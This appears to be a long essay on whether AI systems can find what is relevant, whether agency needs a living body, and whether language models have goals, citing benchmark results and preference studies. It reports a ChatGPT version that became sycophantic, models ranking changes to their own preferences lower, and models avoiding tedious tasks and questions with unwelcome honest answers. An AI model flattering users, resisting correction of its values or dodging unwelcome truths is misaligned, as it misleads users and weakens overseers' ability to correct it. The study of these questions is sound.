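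### How a language model picks out what matters

Language models can deal with Bar-Hillel's sentence without searching through separate facts. Most of them contain a mechanism that engineers call attention. For each word, the model computes how well it matches the words before it, and turns these scores into weights:

weight of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all the words compared.

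For instance, if "pen" has a score of 3 with "box", 1 with "in" and 0 with "the", and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The model mixes information from the three words into its representation of "pen" in these proportions, so "box" has the most influence on which kind of pen it represents. If the text has just mentioned microfilm, that word can get a large weight too. Real models repeat this step many times, and the weights seldom match a person's judgement of relevance this closely.

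Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores when the model predicts text badly. The model does not need a rule for choosing which rule to apply, so it avoids the regress that Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames. It is closer to Dreyfus's rabbit than to the programs he criticised, because learning changes how it responds to input instead of adding items to a list. But the rabbit's learning depended on its hunger, whereas the model's depends on errors in predicting text.

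The word "attention" can make the two look more alike than they are. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) warns against borrowing the word from psychology without justification. He defines attention as selecting information that is relevant to an agent's needs, and a language model may have no needs. He allows that a system without autonomy could be at least as reliable as people, but he would call it only a simulation of intelligence because it would lack the underlying capacities to solve problems and learn on its own.

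Haugeland's prediction about translation has failed. Even Lemelin, who defends Haugeland, accepts that current systems meet the language challenges that defeated earlier ones. But translation is a favourable case for these models, because they have trained on an enormous amount of human writing about embarrassment, pets and playpens. Unfamiliar situations are a harder test of whether a machine can work out what matters.

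### Games without instructions and other tests

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple video games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.50 per cent at launch, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent.

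In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison with other models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Such features affect what information is available to the model as the record of a game grows. Some of the remaining difficulty may therefore lie in keeping track of what matters over a long game, and engineers seem to have supplied part of the solution.

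These results count heavily against the claim that a machine needs emotions or a body like ours to discover what is relevant in an unfamiliar setting. Dreyfus could fairly reply that the games are micro-worlds, because their designers have limited what could matter to a few shapes and controls, even though nobody tells the player which of them do. But this reply weakens his claim. He criticised earlier programs because their makers had fixed the relevant features in advance, and a model playing these games has to find them.

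Longer tasks give a system more chances to lose track of what it is doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model fails half the time. If mistakes that cause failure came at a steady rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would get through any given hour of work without one about 94 per cent of the time.

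| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR said in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the latest figure shows only that the horizon is long. A correction in March had already reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so completing one does not require judging whether it is worth doing.

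FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The first result is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is still very large. Solving such a problem requires finding the few useful ideas among thousands of theorems, the kind of search at which the program with 1,000 facts failed. But Dreyfus always expected computers to do well at abstract reasoning, and here a mathematician has already chosen a question with a definite answer.

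### Work that nobody has marked out in advance

Research is a better test of Haugeland's and Cantwell Smith's ideas, because researchers also have to decide which results matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

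We would expect this pattern if Haugeland is right. The agents could carry out the work, so they may have had trouble choosing what to do or recognising what the findings were worth. But two cases are very few, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the study. Human researchers who care a great deal also write papers that experts reject. Showing that caring makes the difference would require comparing the agents with people of similar skill and finding that the agents go wrong in a different way.

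OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so the people who stepped in were responsible for some of the agents' apparent ability to stay on course. It is unclear from the figure what they did. The interventions would support Cantwell Smith's view if people were correcting agents that had started to solve the wrong problem, but not if they were supplying missing passwords.

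### Care that comes from people

Defenders of the caring view can accept all the successes and argue that humans do the caring. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, write that motivation is widely thought to be an integral part of intelligence, but that the user or trainer has to supply it even for advanced deep-learning systems. Boddington (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of ‘rationality’*, quotes Stuart Russell's similar view that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them.

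Human concerns can reach a language model in several ways. People write mostly about what matters to them, so a report of a race mentions a horse's allergy if it explains why the horse lost, but not the colour of the stable door. Trainers then reward answers that address what someone wanted to know. Finally, the user sets a task and objects when the answer misses the point. Similarly, a mapmaker leaves out nearly everything except what travellers care about, and a delivery robot could follow the map without caring where it goes.

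This defence is plausible, and it preserves the claim that a machine's criteria for what is relevant to people must come from people, which is not very surprising because what is relevant to people depends on what they need. Outside human affairs, a machine can learn what is relevant from much less. AlphaZero learned which features of a Go position matter from only the rules and its win-or-loss reward.

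But the defence requires giving up the claim that a system must itself care, at the time, to tell what is relevant. The businessman who could still play bridge after his brain damage also counts against that claim, since he could evidently tell which cards mattered. He had learned the game before the damage, though, so his case leaves open whether learning requires caring. Language models suggest that if it does, the caring need not be the learner's own.

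A more limited prediction could still be true. If machines rely on human concerns, they should do worst where those concerns have left few traces, such as in a new kind of project with no instructions, no score and nobody to ask. Dreyfus's exception for networks with trainers fits this prediction. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against it, and the rejected research results count slightly in its favour. It would become much less likely if agents that nobody was steering began to produce research that experts accepted, and more likely if agents kept failing at this while improving at everything else.

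Lemelin, by contrast, argues that understanding requires caring, even in models that pass every test Haugeland set. No benchmark could refute this, because it is a claim about what understanding is, so we have to judge it by the arguments for it. If he is right, even a model that translated the story about the rat flawlessly would not understand embarrassment. But someone who holds this view can't cite a machine's mistakes as evidence for it, since the machine's successes would not have counted against it.

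The view that relevance requires caring becomes untestable when its defenders credit every success to the people who built the machine and blame every failure on the machine's own lack of care. Every machine is built by people who care about something, so no result could count against the view. The view is equally empty if any machine that can find what is relevant counts as caring. A chess program would then care about its queen, and caring could no longer explain how a system tells what is relevant.

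## Does agency require a living body that can fail?

Caring can explain intelligent behaviour only if there is an independent way to tell which systems care. Enactivism, which traces the mind back to the activity of living things, offers one. On this view, things matter to a system if it has to keep itself in existence and might fail. A bacterium therefore has something at stake, while a chess program does not, however well it plays.

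### From staying alive to having purposes

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts because its matter stays put, an animal must continually replace its matter or die. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. In a bacterium, enzymes turn sugar into the materials for more enzymes and for the cell's membrane, which keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

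The bacterium has to keep this up and can fail, so some events are good for it and others are bad. Sugar keeps the process going and a poison that dissolves the membrane ends it, whether or not anyone observes it. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson concludes that the bacterium's surroundings have a meaning for it. Sugar is food only for something that can live on it. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues give the example of water, which is as thick as syrup to a microscopic paramecium but thin to a porpoise. Enactivists call it "sense-making" when a creature responds to things according to what they mean for its own life.

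In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A system that merely produces itself is either alive or dead, and nothing about self-production makes it treat a slow decline as worse than good health. A cell that did the same thing until its sugar ran out would not be making sense of anything. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement, which he called adaptivity, that the system must detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act to avoid reaching them. Thirst, for example, makes people drink long before they are in danger.

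Adaptivity also helps answer an obvious counterexample, the candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it and, like an organism, can go out of existence. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a flame does not make its own parts and burns its fuel as fast as it can, whereas organisms store food and look for more. This is a real difference between flames and bacteria, but it is less clear that it explains why anything matters to a bacterium. Whether something helps the process continue is a fact of chemistry, while whether it matters to the bacterium sounds like a fact about a point of view. Enactivists think these are the same fact in a self-maintaining, adaptive system, but a critic can accept all the biology and still deny that.

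### Three conditions for an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde started from what most definitions of agency have in common, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and asked what each part requires. Their answer has become the most widely used enactive definition, according to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. It consists of three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

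- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so an observer does not have to decide where it begins and ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does. Someone who reaches for a bicycle meets this condition, and someone whom the wind blows into it does not.
- Normativity: the system regulates its behaviour by norms that come from its own conditions of existence. A hiccup starts inside a person but answers to no norm.

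A movement can serve someone's norms without being their action. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement is good for the patient, but the nurse is the one acting.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to a bacterium and to ChatGPT. They do not discuss thermostats, but it is also fairly clear whether a thermostat meets the conditions.

| | Bacterium | Thermostat | Language model |
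|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Yes. It builds its own enzymes and membrane | No. A factory built it, and an observer decides whether the boiler counts as part of it | No. People build and maintain it, and its own activity does not produce it |
| Asymmetry | Yes. It changes how it swims as the sugar around it changes | Hardly. The temperature of the room throws the switch | Partly. A prompt starts it, but its own output then steers it |
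| Norms of its own | Yes. Sugar sustains it and poison destroys it | No. The householder picks the temperature | No. Its trainers choose the measure of error, and it does not risk decay if it does badly |

Unlike with a bacterium, it is not obvious which thing the language model is. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it could be the text passing through the system, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the underlying hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating.

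They think the model partly meets the asymmetry condition because it reads each word it produces before choosing the next. They compare it to something rolling downhill that can reshape the hill as it goes. Software that lets the model keep notes, make plans and use tools strengthens this effect. However strong the effect, they do not think the model would be an agent unless it also met the other two conditions.

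One of their arguments is weaker now than when it was first made. They take ChatGPT's failure to detect its mistakes unless prompted as a sign that it lacks norms. But they also report that developers now train "reasoning" models to plan and to evaluate their own work, and such a model can catch an error halfway through an answer. The rest of their case does not depend on this argument, because a model that corrects its mistakes still loses nothing by leaving them in.

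Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that does not depend on what a system is made of. They distinguish systems that only react, systems that transform information by a fixed rule, and systems whose own activity changes the rule. Only the last kind could be agents, though they do not claim that all of them are. Thermostats fail the test, but the lower boundary looks blurred, because the paper places ordinary on/off thermostats among the systems that only react and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are much the same device, among those with a fixed rule. A language model would seem to pass during training, while its connections are changing, and to fail once they are fixed. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, a company that grows living neurons on chips, and has an interest in a standard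 that both neurons and silicon could meet.

The enactive definition may not require life as strictly as it first appears to. Barandiaran and Almendros say that habits, as well as metabolism, can make something an individual with norms. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because of who she has become through years of writing, although getting it right meets no metabolic need. A habit can even work against survival. Each cigarette strengthens the urge for the next, so smoking sustains itself while harming the smoker.

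In people, these habits grow in a living body. But if a self-sustaining network of habits can supply norms that biology does not, showing that the network needs a metabolism requires a further argument. Companies raise a similar difficulty. Fourie discusses the philosopher Christian List's view that firms and states are real agents with goals. A firm replaces its staff, defends its position and can go bankrupt, but it has no living body of its own. An enactivist can answer that the firm is made up of people who have living bodies.

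### Do norms have to come from self-preservation?

The enactive argument depends on the claim that a system's own norms must come, at least originally, from its need to maintain itself. Animals give some reason to doubt this. Pacific salmon stop eating as they swim upriver to spawn, and die soon afterwards. Their behaviour looks highly purposeful, but it doesn't help them maintain themselves.

Natural selection easily explains why salmon swim upriver, since those that did so left descendants. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan therefore ground norms in selection. In her view, a heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping blood led earlier hearts to be copied.

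Selection may even be the better explanation for the enactivists' favourite example. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food and ignores others that it can use. What attracts it depends on its receptors, which past selection shaped, and not directly on its present needs. Jaeger and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that bacteria learned to tell good from bad through trial and error over countless generations.

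If selection can supply norms, training might supply them too. Training keeps some patterns of behaviour and discards others because of their results, which is why Butlin could count a game-playing program as a minimal agent. Enactivists reply that a history of selection does not explain why anything matters to the system now. The replica formed by chance in a swamp supports their reply. Butlin had to say it was not yet an agent, but it would starve without food, so on the enactive view it has something at stake from the first moment.

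Each account handles the case that is a problem for the other. Norms therefore seem to have more than one possible source, in which case keeping oneself alive is one way to become an agent but perhaps not the only one.

Jaeger and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system that cannot perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, has no reason to act. The Greek gods cannot die, but in the stories they fall in love, take sides in wars and hold grudges. If those stories make sense, mortality is not part of what it means to want something. The gods can be wounded, so they are not a perfect counterexample, but even an invulnerable Zeus could presumably want Troy to fall. The claim is more plausible as an account of where the first wants came from, since creatures that did not need to eat might never have evolved any.

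### Uses that nobody can list

The argument so far concerns only whether a machine acts for itself. Some biologists think that lacking a living organisation also limits what it can do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can achieve general intelligence, because none can find new affordances. An affordance is something the surroundings allow a creature to do, as a step allows climbing.

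Their main example is an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, weigh down paper, hold wine bottles or crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses beforehand or deduce one from another. *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a 2021 paper by Kauffman and Roli, makes the same point about proteins, which may speed up a reaction in one place and act as a strut in another.

Roli and colleagues then argue that a program needs a fixed stock of categories and operations, which they call its ontology. On their account, the program can combine these in a vast number of ways, but only by deduction, so it can never find a property that its ontology did not already contain, at least implicitly. They compare the program to a child with a box of Lego bricks. The child can build an enormous number of things with the bricks alone, but once the child also has sticky tape and a cutter,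 nobody can list what is possible.

They do not think a body would help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to do it with. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would not know that the block's hardness was relevant and its movement to the left was not. If the solution took several steps, the robot would have no way to tell that it was getting closer until it had succeeded.

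This argument depends on the premise that an algorithm cannot get beyond its starting categories. That is true in the sense that a program's output follows from its code, its stored data and its input. But the starting categories can be very small, such as the dots in a picture. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white dots can form 2^10,000 different pictures, a number more than 3,000 digits long, and nearly all of them show something no programmer ever thought of. Just as a writer can produce a new book with an alphabet of 26 letters, a system that describes the world in dots can learn to recognise a sharp corner.

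Programs have used objects in ways their makers did not expect. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI let simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. The hiders then began locking the ramps away. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and slide it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

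Roli and colleagues could answer with an argument they make about Avida, a simulation of evolving digital creatures. They say that everything such creatures discover was already implicit in the rules when someone set the simulation up. That is true of the sliding box, but the laws of physics also allowed hard corners to crack coconuts before any animal tried it. If a use counts as new only when nothing already in the world implied it, crows don't discover new uses either. The seekers did discover one if a use only has to be new to the user.

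Roli and colleagues would say that the real world, unlike a simulation, cannot be fully described in advance. That may be true, but robots also operate in the real world, and the difficulty Roli and colleagues describe for them is one of search, which crows also face. Engineers have ideas about how to guide the search. *Robot tool use*, a survey, describes models that treat an affordance as a relation between an object, an action and its effect. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* suggests how a robot that had learned to drive nails might manage without a hammer. It would search its memory for objects that had felt most like a hammer when it handled them, and find rocks. Facts about hammers don't logically imply anything about rocks, but similarity is often a good enough guide. The method is a proposal, not a result, but it shows that a program need not deduce a use to find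 it.

Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own history. One commenter in a forum discussion of the paper replied that a language model has plenty of internal history, in its trained connections and in the text it has just processed. The reply seems right on this narrow point, since two copies of a program with different stored data will treat the same input differently. Roli and colleagues could object that the stored data also came from outside the program, but a crow's genes and everything it has learned came from outside the crow too.

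Their conclusion is also milder than their title suggests. They argue that any given formal model will always miss some behaviour of organisms, though people can extend the model each time. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and they note that mathematicians rarely run into such truths in practice. This limit does not show that machines must fail at any particular task.

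### Can an algorithm find what is relevant?

Jaeger and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. They say organisms live in a "large world", with an indefinite number of features that might matter, whereas an algorithm operates in a "small world" that someone has already defined. Before an organism can solve a problem, it must pick out what is relevant to it, which they call relevance realization. They argue that no algorithm can fully do this.

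They give three reasons. Nobody can list every feature that might be relevant in some situation. Relevant features have nothing in common that a program could look for, since a smell may matter in one place and a date in another. If a program treats the choice of relevant features as a search for the best answer, it first has to decide where to search, which starts the same kind of regress that Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames.

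That regress threatens any system that must decide what is relevant before it does anything. Jaeger and colleagues explain how organisms escape it. A bacterium does not choose which chemicals to consider, because evolution gave it receptors for only some of them. In animals, experience also refines what they respond to. But a machine can escape the regress in the same way through training, as language models do. The regress therefore shows that judging relevance cannot always require a prior explicit decision, but not that only living things can stop it.

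Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A cell makes the enzymes that carry out its production, whereas a factory's machines are made by someone else. Rosen argued that no computable model can completely capture a system that is closed in this way. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have since written his diagram of such a system as a program, but reply that Rosen never denied that one could model much of what an organism does.

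Even if Rosen was right, a limit on machine performance would follow only if a machine had to be a complete model of an organism to match it at some task. Jaeger and colleagues grant that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, though they call the mimicry superficial. But if the mimicry leads to the right action, the mimic differs from the real thing in agency rather than performance.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence and will belong to a complex system, the human organism, whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour depends on its whole history. They claim that no mathematical model can capture such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that computers can only run mathematical models. They conclude that no computer will ever have a will, and that fears of machines that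 want to dominate people are groundless.

The weak point is the assumption that engineers must be able to model a capacity before a machine can have it. Evolution produced creatures with wills without using a model, and training produces abilities that nobody has modelled. Landgrebe and Smith applied the same reasoning to conversation and concluded that machines would not master human language. In 2024 Barandiaran and Almendros, who do not want to overstate what machines are, wrote that people cannot tell an ordinary conversation with a language model from one with a person. Nobody had produced the model of human speakers that Landgrebe and Smith thought necessary. This removes their reason for ruling out a machine with a will, though it does not show that such a machine is possible.

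They could reply that by "will" they mean something only an organism has. Their conclusion would then follow from the definition, but it would offer much less reassurance, because a machine without a will in that sense might still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

### Building machines that need something

If agency requires something to be at stake, engineers could try to build a robot that can be harmed. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in their 2019 paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They suggested making robots vulnerable on purpose, instead of tough as engineers usually do. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors that register strain and damage, and the task of keeping those bodies within safe limits. Such a robot would judge events by how they affected its body. Man and Damasio thought it might develop something equivalent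 to feelings, and that it would cope better with new situations.

They tested part of the idea in 2022 with Hartmut Neven, using a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. A wrong answer affects an ordinary network only through training, but the things this network classified could raise or lower its own rate of learning, so it had to recognise them correctly to keep itself in working order. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture, it adapted better than an ordinary network, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. This is evidence that a kind of vulnerability can improve performance, although the task was simple and the network had no body.

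Robots with needs are much older than this proposal. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises" that wandered towards moderate light and avoided bright light. As their batteries ran down, bright light began to attract them, which led them to a lit hutch with a charger inside. Each contained only a couple of valves, but a visitor who did not know the circuit might well have said they were hungry.

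Di Paolo built a subtler example in 2000, a simulated robot that moved towards lights. Its artificial neurons had a target range of activity, and their connections changed whenever activity went outside it. He then swapped the robot's left and right sensors. At first it moved away from the lights. Its neurons left their target range, its connections kept changing, and after a long time it was approaching lights again, though nobody had trained it for the swap. Di Paolo had made its internal stability depend on approaching lights, so changes that restored stability tended to restore that behaviour too.

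Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained simulated animals with the homeostatic rewards that Keramati and Gutkin had proposed. The animals learned to move about and find what they needed, and they changed their behaviour according to the state of their bodies.

Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory came closest to building a robot with a metabolism. Their EcoBots ran on fuel cells in which bacteria digested food and released electricity. One ran on dead flies, and a later one could take in food and get rid of its waste. The robots moved extremely slowly. Only the bacteria met the enactive conditions, and they could have survived outside the robot.

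None of these machines comes close to the abilities of a language model, which has no built-in needs. At present, vulnerability looks useful for some kinds of adaptation but not necessary for a wide range of skills. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) takes a position between the enactivists and their critics. She argues that agents need bodies because they must be able to sense and change the world, but that a robot's body would be enough. She also argues that current technology already provides most of what is needed.

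### Is a simulated need a need?

Whether a machine of this kind has needs, or only internal states that its makers call needs, depends on what a need is. If needing something means having a variable that controls behaviour in the right way, a program can have needs, just as a simulated calculator really does add. If it means that something will really come to an end when the need isn't met, a simulated need is more like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet.

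The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. The digital creatures in Avida are small programs that copy themselves, and new copies overwrite old ones. Their food is simulated, but a creature that fails to reproduce in time really does disappear from the computer's memory, so it can fail in a real sense. However, it does not make itself, because the computer maintains the memory it is stored in whether it does well or badly. A bacterium also gets its atoms from outside, but it has to build and repair its own molecules.

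The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar point in *Being You* (2021). He thinks that an animal's drive to stay alive underlies its moods, emotions and goals, and that this drive extends down to each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. A robot that keeps its battery charged has a need only as a whole machine, because parts such as its processor and wheels do not maintain themselves.

The robot's failure is also usually reversible. If one of Walter's tortoises ran out of power, he could recharge it and it would carry on as before. An engineer could give a robot a memory that was permanently erased when it lost power, but that alone probably would not make it an agent. Suppose two such robots have identical parts and behave identically, but someone has secretly stored a backup copy of one of them. It would be very odd if the backup meant that only the other robot acted for purposes of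 its own. So the mere possibility of permanent loss does not seem to make a robot an agent. Enactivists can agree, because they think the danger of failing matters only in a system that produces and maintains itself through its own activity, which neither robot does.

An artificial system might eventually meet even that standard. Roli and colleagues exempt robots built from living cells from their argument. They are curious about such robots but equally apprehensive, because a machine that really chose its own goals would have no reason to share ours. Chemists are starting from nonliving material instead. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which works towards a general theory of agency, cites a 2025 paper on artificial cells that grow and reproduce but contain nothing biological. If such cells also learned to steer towards what sustains them, they would have a strong claim to be agents by the enactive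 definition, though they might well have very little intelligence.

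## Do present AI systems have goals of their own?

A language model can write software and explain mathematics, but unlike an artificial cell, it has no metabolism to maintain. If it has goals of its own, they must come from something other than a need to survive.

Researchers have looked for goals of this kind in AI models by having the models choose between outcomes or tasks, then checking whether the choices predict their other behavior. Critics doubt that any such result could matter, because people built the models, trained them and told them what to do.

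### Where a model's goals could come from

A language model first learns to predict text. It sees part of a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. The training procedure then adjusts its connections to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next).

The penalty is 0.69 if a model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave the word 0.9.

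Training a model to predict the next word does not give it the goal of predicting well. A system with that goal would have a reason to steer its conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as nursery rhymes. But the training never rewards steering, because the next word in the passage is the same whatever the model predicts. By Butlin's standard, a model at this stage, like AlexNet, is not an agent.

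Training a model to predict text may still produce states that work like beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that training might create an accurate map of the world as a by-product, because such a map would help the model predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found activity inside language models that reliably encoded places and times.

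Desires are a harder case. A model continuing a story about a woman running for a train benefits from keeping track of what she wants, but it can do this without wanting to catch a train itself, just as a novelist can.

The next stage of training teaches the model to follow instructions. Trainers show it good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people rate highly. This gives it a fairly stable character as a helpful assistant, but it can also produce tendencies that nobody wanted. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change apparently meant to make it more supportive had made it sycophantic and less useful.

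Many models then go through reinforcement learning on longer tasks. For example, a model tries to repair a program and gets a reward if the program passes its tests. Its early steps now affect what it faces later, so a model trained this way may meet Butlin's minimal standard. The training also favours persistence, since a model that gives up after one failed repair gets no reward.

Finally, the prompt supplies the model's immediate task. The same model can help someone get a high price for a bicycle in one conversation and help the buyer negotiate a lower price in another. Neither aim lasts beyond its conversation. If a model has goals of its own, they are more likely to be tendencies that it acquired in training and that appear across many different prompts.

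### Do a model's choices fit a single ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for lasting preferences in 23 models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

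They then gave every outcome a score that varies randomly around a mean, and looked for the means and variances that best fitted the choices:

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((mean of X − mean of Y) ÷ √(variance of X + variance of Y)).

Φ uses the normal, bell-shaped curve to convert the result into a probability. If a parrot has a mean score of 1 and a kayak a mean score of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

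The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

Other results resembled the behaviour of someone with goals. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes, much as decision theory requires. They tended to value a situation according to where it was likely to lead. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

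The models had some preferences that no company would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot. This looks a little like the desires about desires that Frankfurt thought distinctive of persons, although ranking a description of a change is much less than trying to prevent the change.

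Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". But a model could also answer consistently because it has learned what people tend to value, just as an actor who has read about Napoleon could answer a questionnaire as him. The rankings of larger models were more alike, which the researchers suspect comes from training on much of the same text. That fits the explanation that models have learned what people value, but it would also fit real preferences that came from a shared source.

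The researchers also read the scores from activity inside the models, and in the largest models these readings predicted choices about as well as the original method. So the models contain information about which outcomes they will choose. To find out whether this information guides their choices, someone would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed.

A similar test would help with emotion. A model that writes a frightened character's lines probably needs some internal state that tracks fear, but finding that state would not show that the model was afraid. If strengthening the state also made the model abandon risky plans in its own work, it would serve part of the function that Simon gave to emotion. It would still be unclear whether the model felt anything. Chai and Railton say that chatbots have no affect and simulate traits such as supportiveness only "in a shallow,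 behavioral way".

### How stable the choices are

The formula treats every inconsistency as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption and finds that it fails. Suppose a model chooses X over Y, and Y over Z, 90 per cent of the time each. By the formula, it should choose X over Z at least 90 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, its choices contain no cycle, but a single ranking with independent noise does not explain them.

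Violations like this were too large in real models to be explained by noise, and the choices remained inconsistent when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The title suggests that this happens because a model uses several rankings. It might compare a parrot with a kayak by how enjoyable they are, and a kayak with a vaccine by how many people benefit.

People's preferences can be inconsistent too. Someone may prefer a cheap flat to a pretty one and a pretty one to a large one, yet hesitate between the cheap one and the large one. We don't conclude from this that the person wants nothing. The result is therefore evidence against each model having a single, consistent set of values, but not against the models having preferences.

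*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position. Averaging over both orders of the options removes this bias from the scores, but a reader who sees only the scores may not realise how many choices had nothing to do with the outcomes. For example, a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly indifferent between the outcomes.

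### Choosing a task and then doing it

People often say they would enjoy a task but do something else when they have the chance to do it. Wang and colleagues therefore made each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the researchers compared tasks that needed equally long answers. This difference was greater in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.49 in the least favourable version of the analysis, which left out Google's Gemini models.

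In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers wrote 20 others by letting models write whatever they liked and then working out what questions would have produced those texts. Nearly every model favoured these "leisure" questions over all the other kinds. Requests for ethical judgements or product recommendations were among the least popular.

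The researchers reported the strength of these preferences as Elo scores, which chess players use for rating each other:

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of Y − score of X) ÷ 400)).

The most and least popular kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the more popular kind about 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. That feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce an even chance of selection to about 14 per cent.

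In a third experiment, models chose between professional tasks and began work on them. They tended to choose scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The models agreed with each other less about these tasks than about the questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain them. For example, models avoid tedious work even though training often rewards them for doing it. But a preference that no trainer intended may still come from the training text, which includes a great deal of human writing about how boring such work is.

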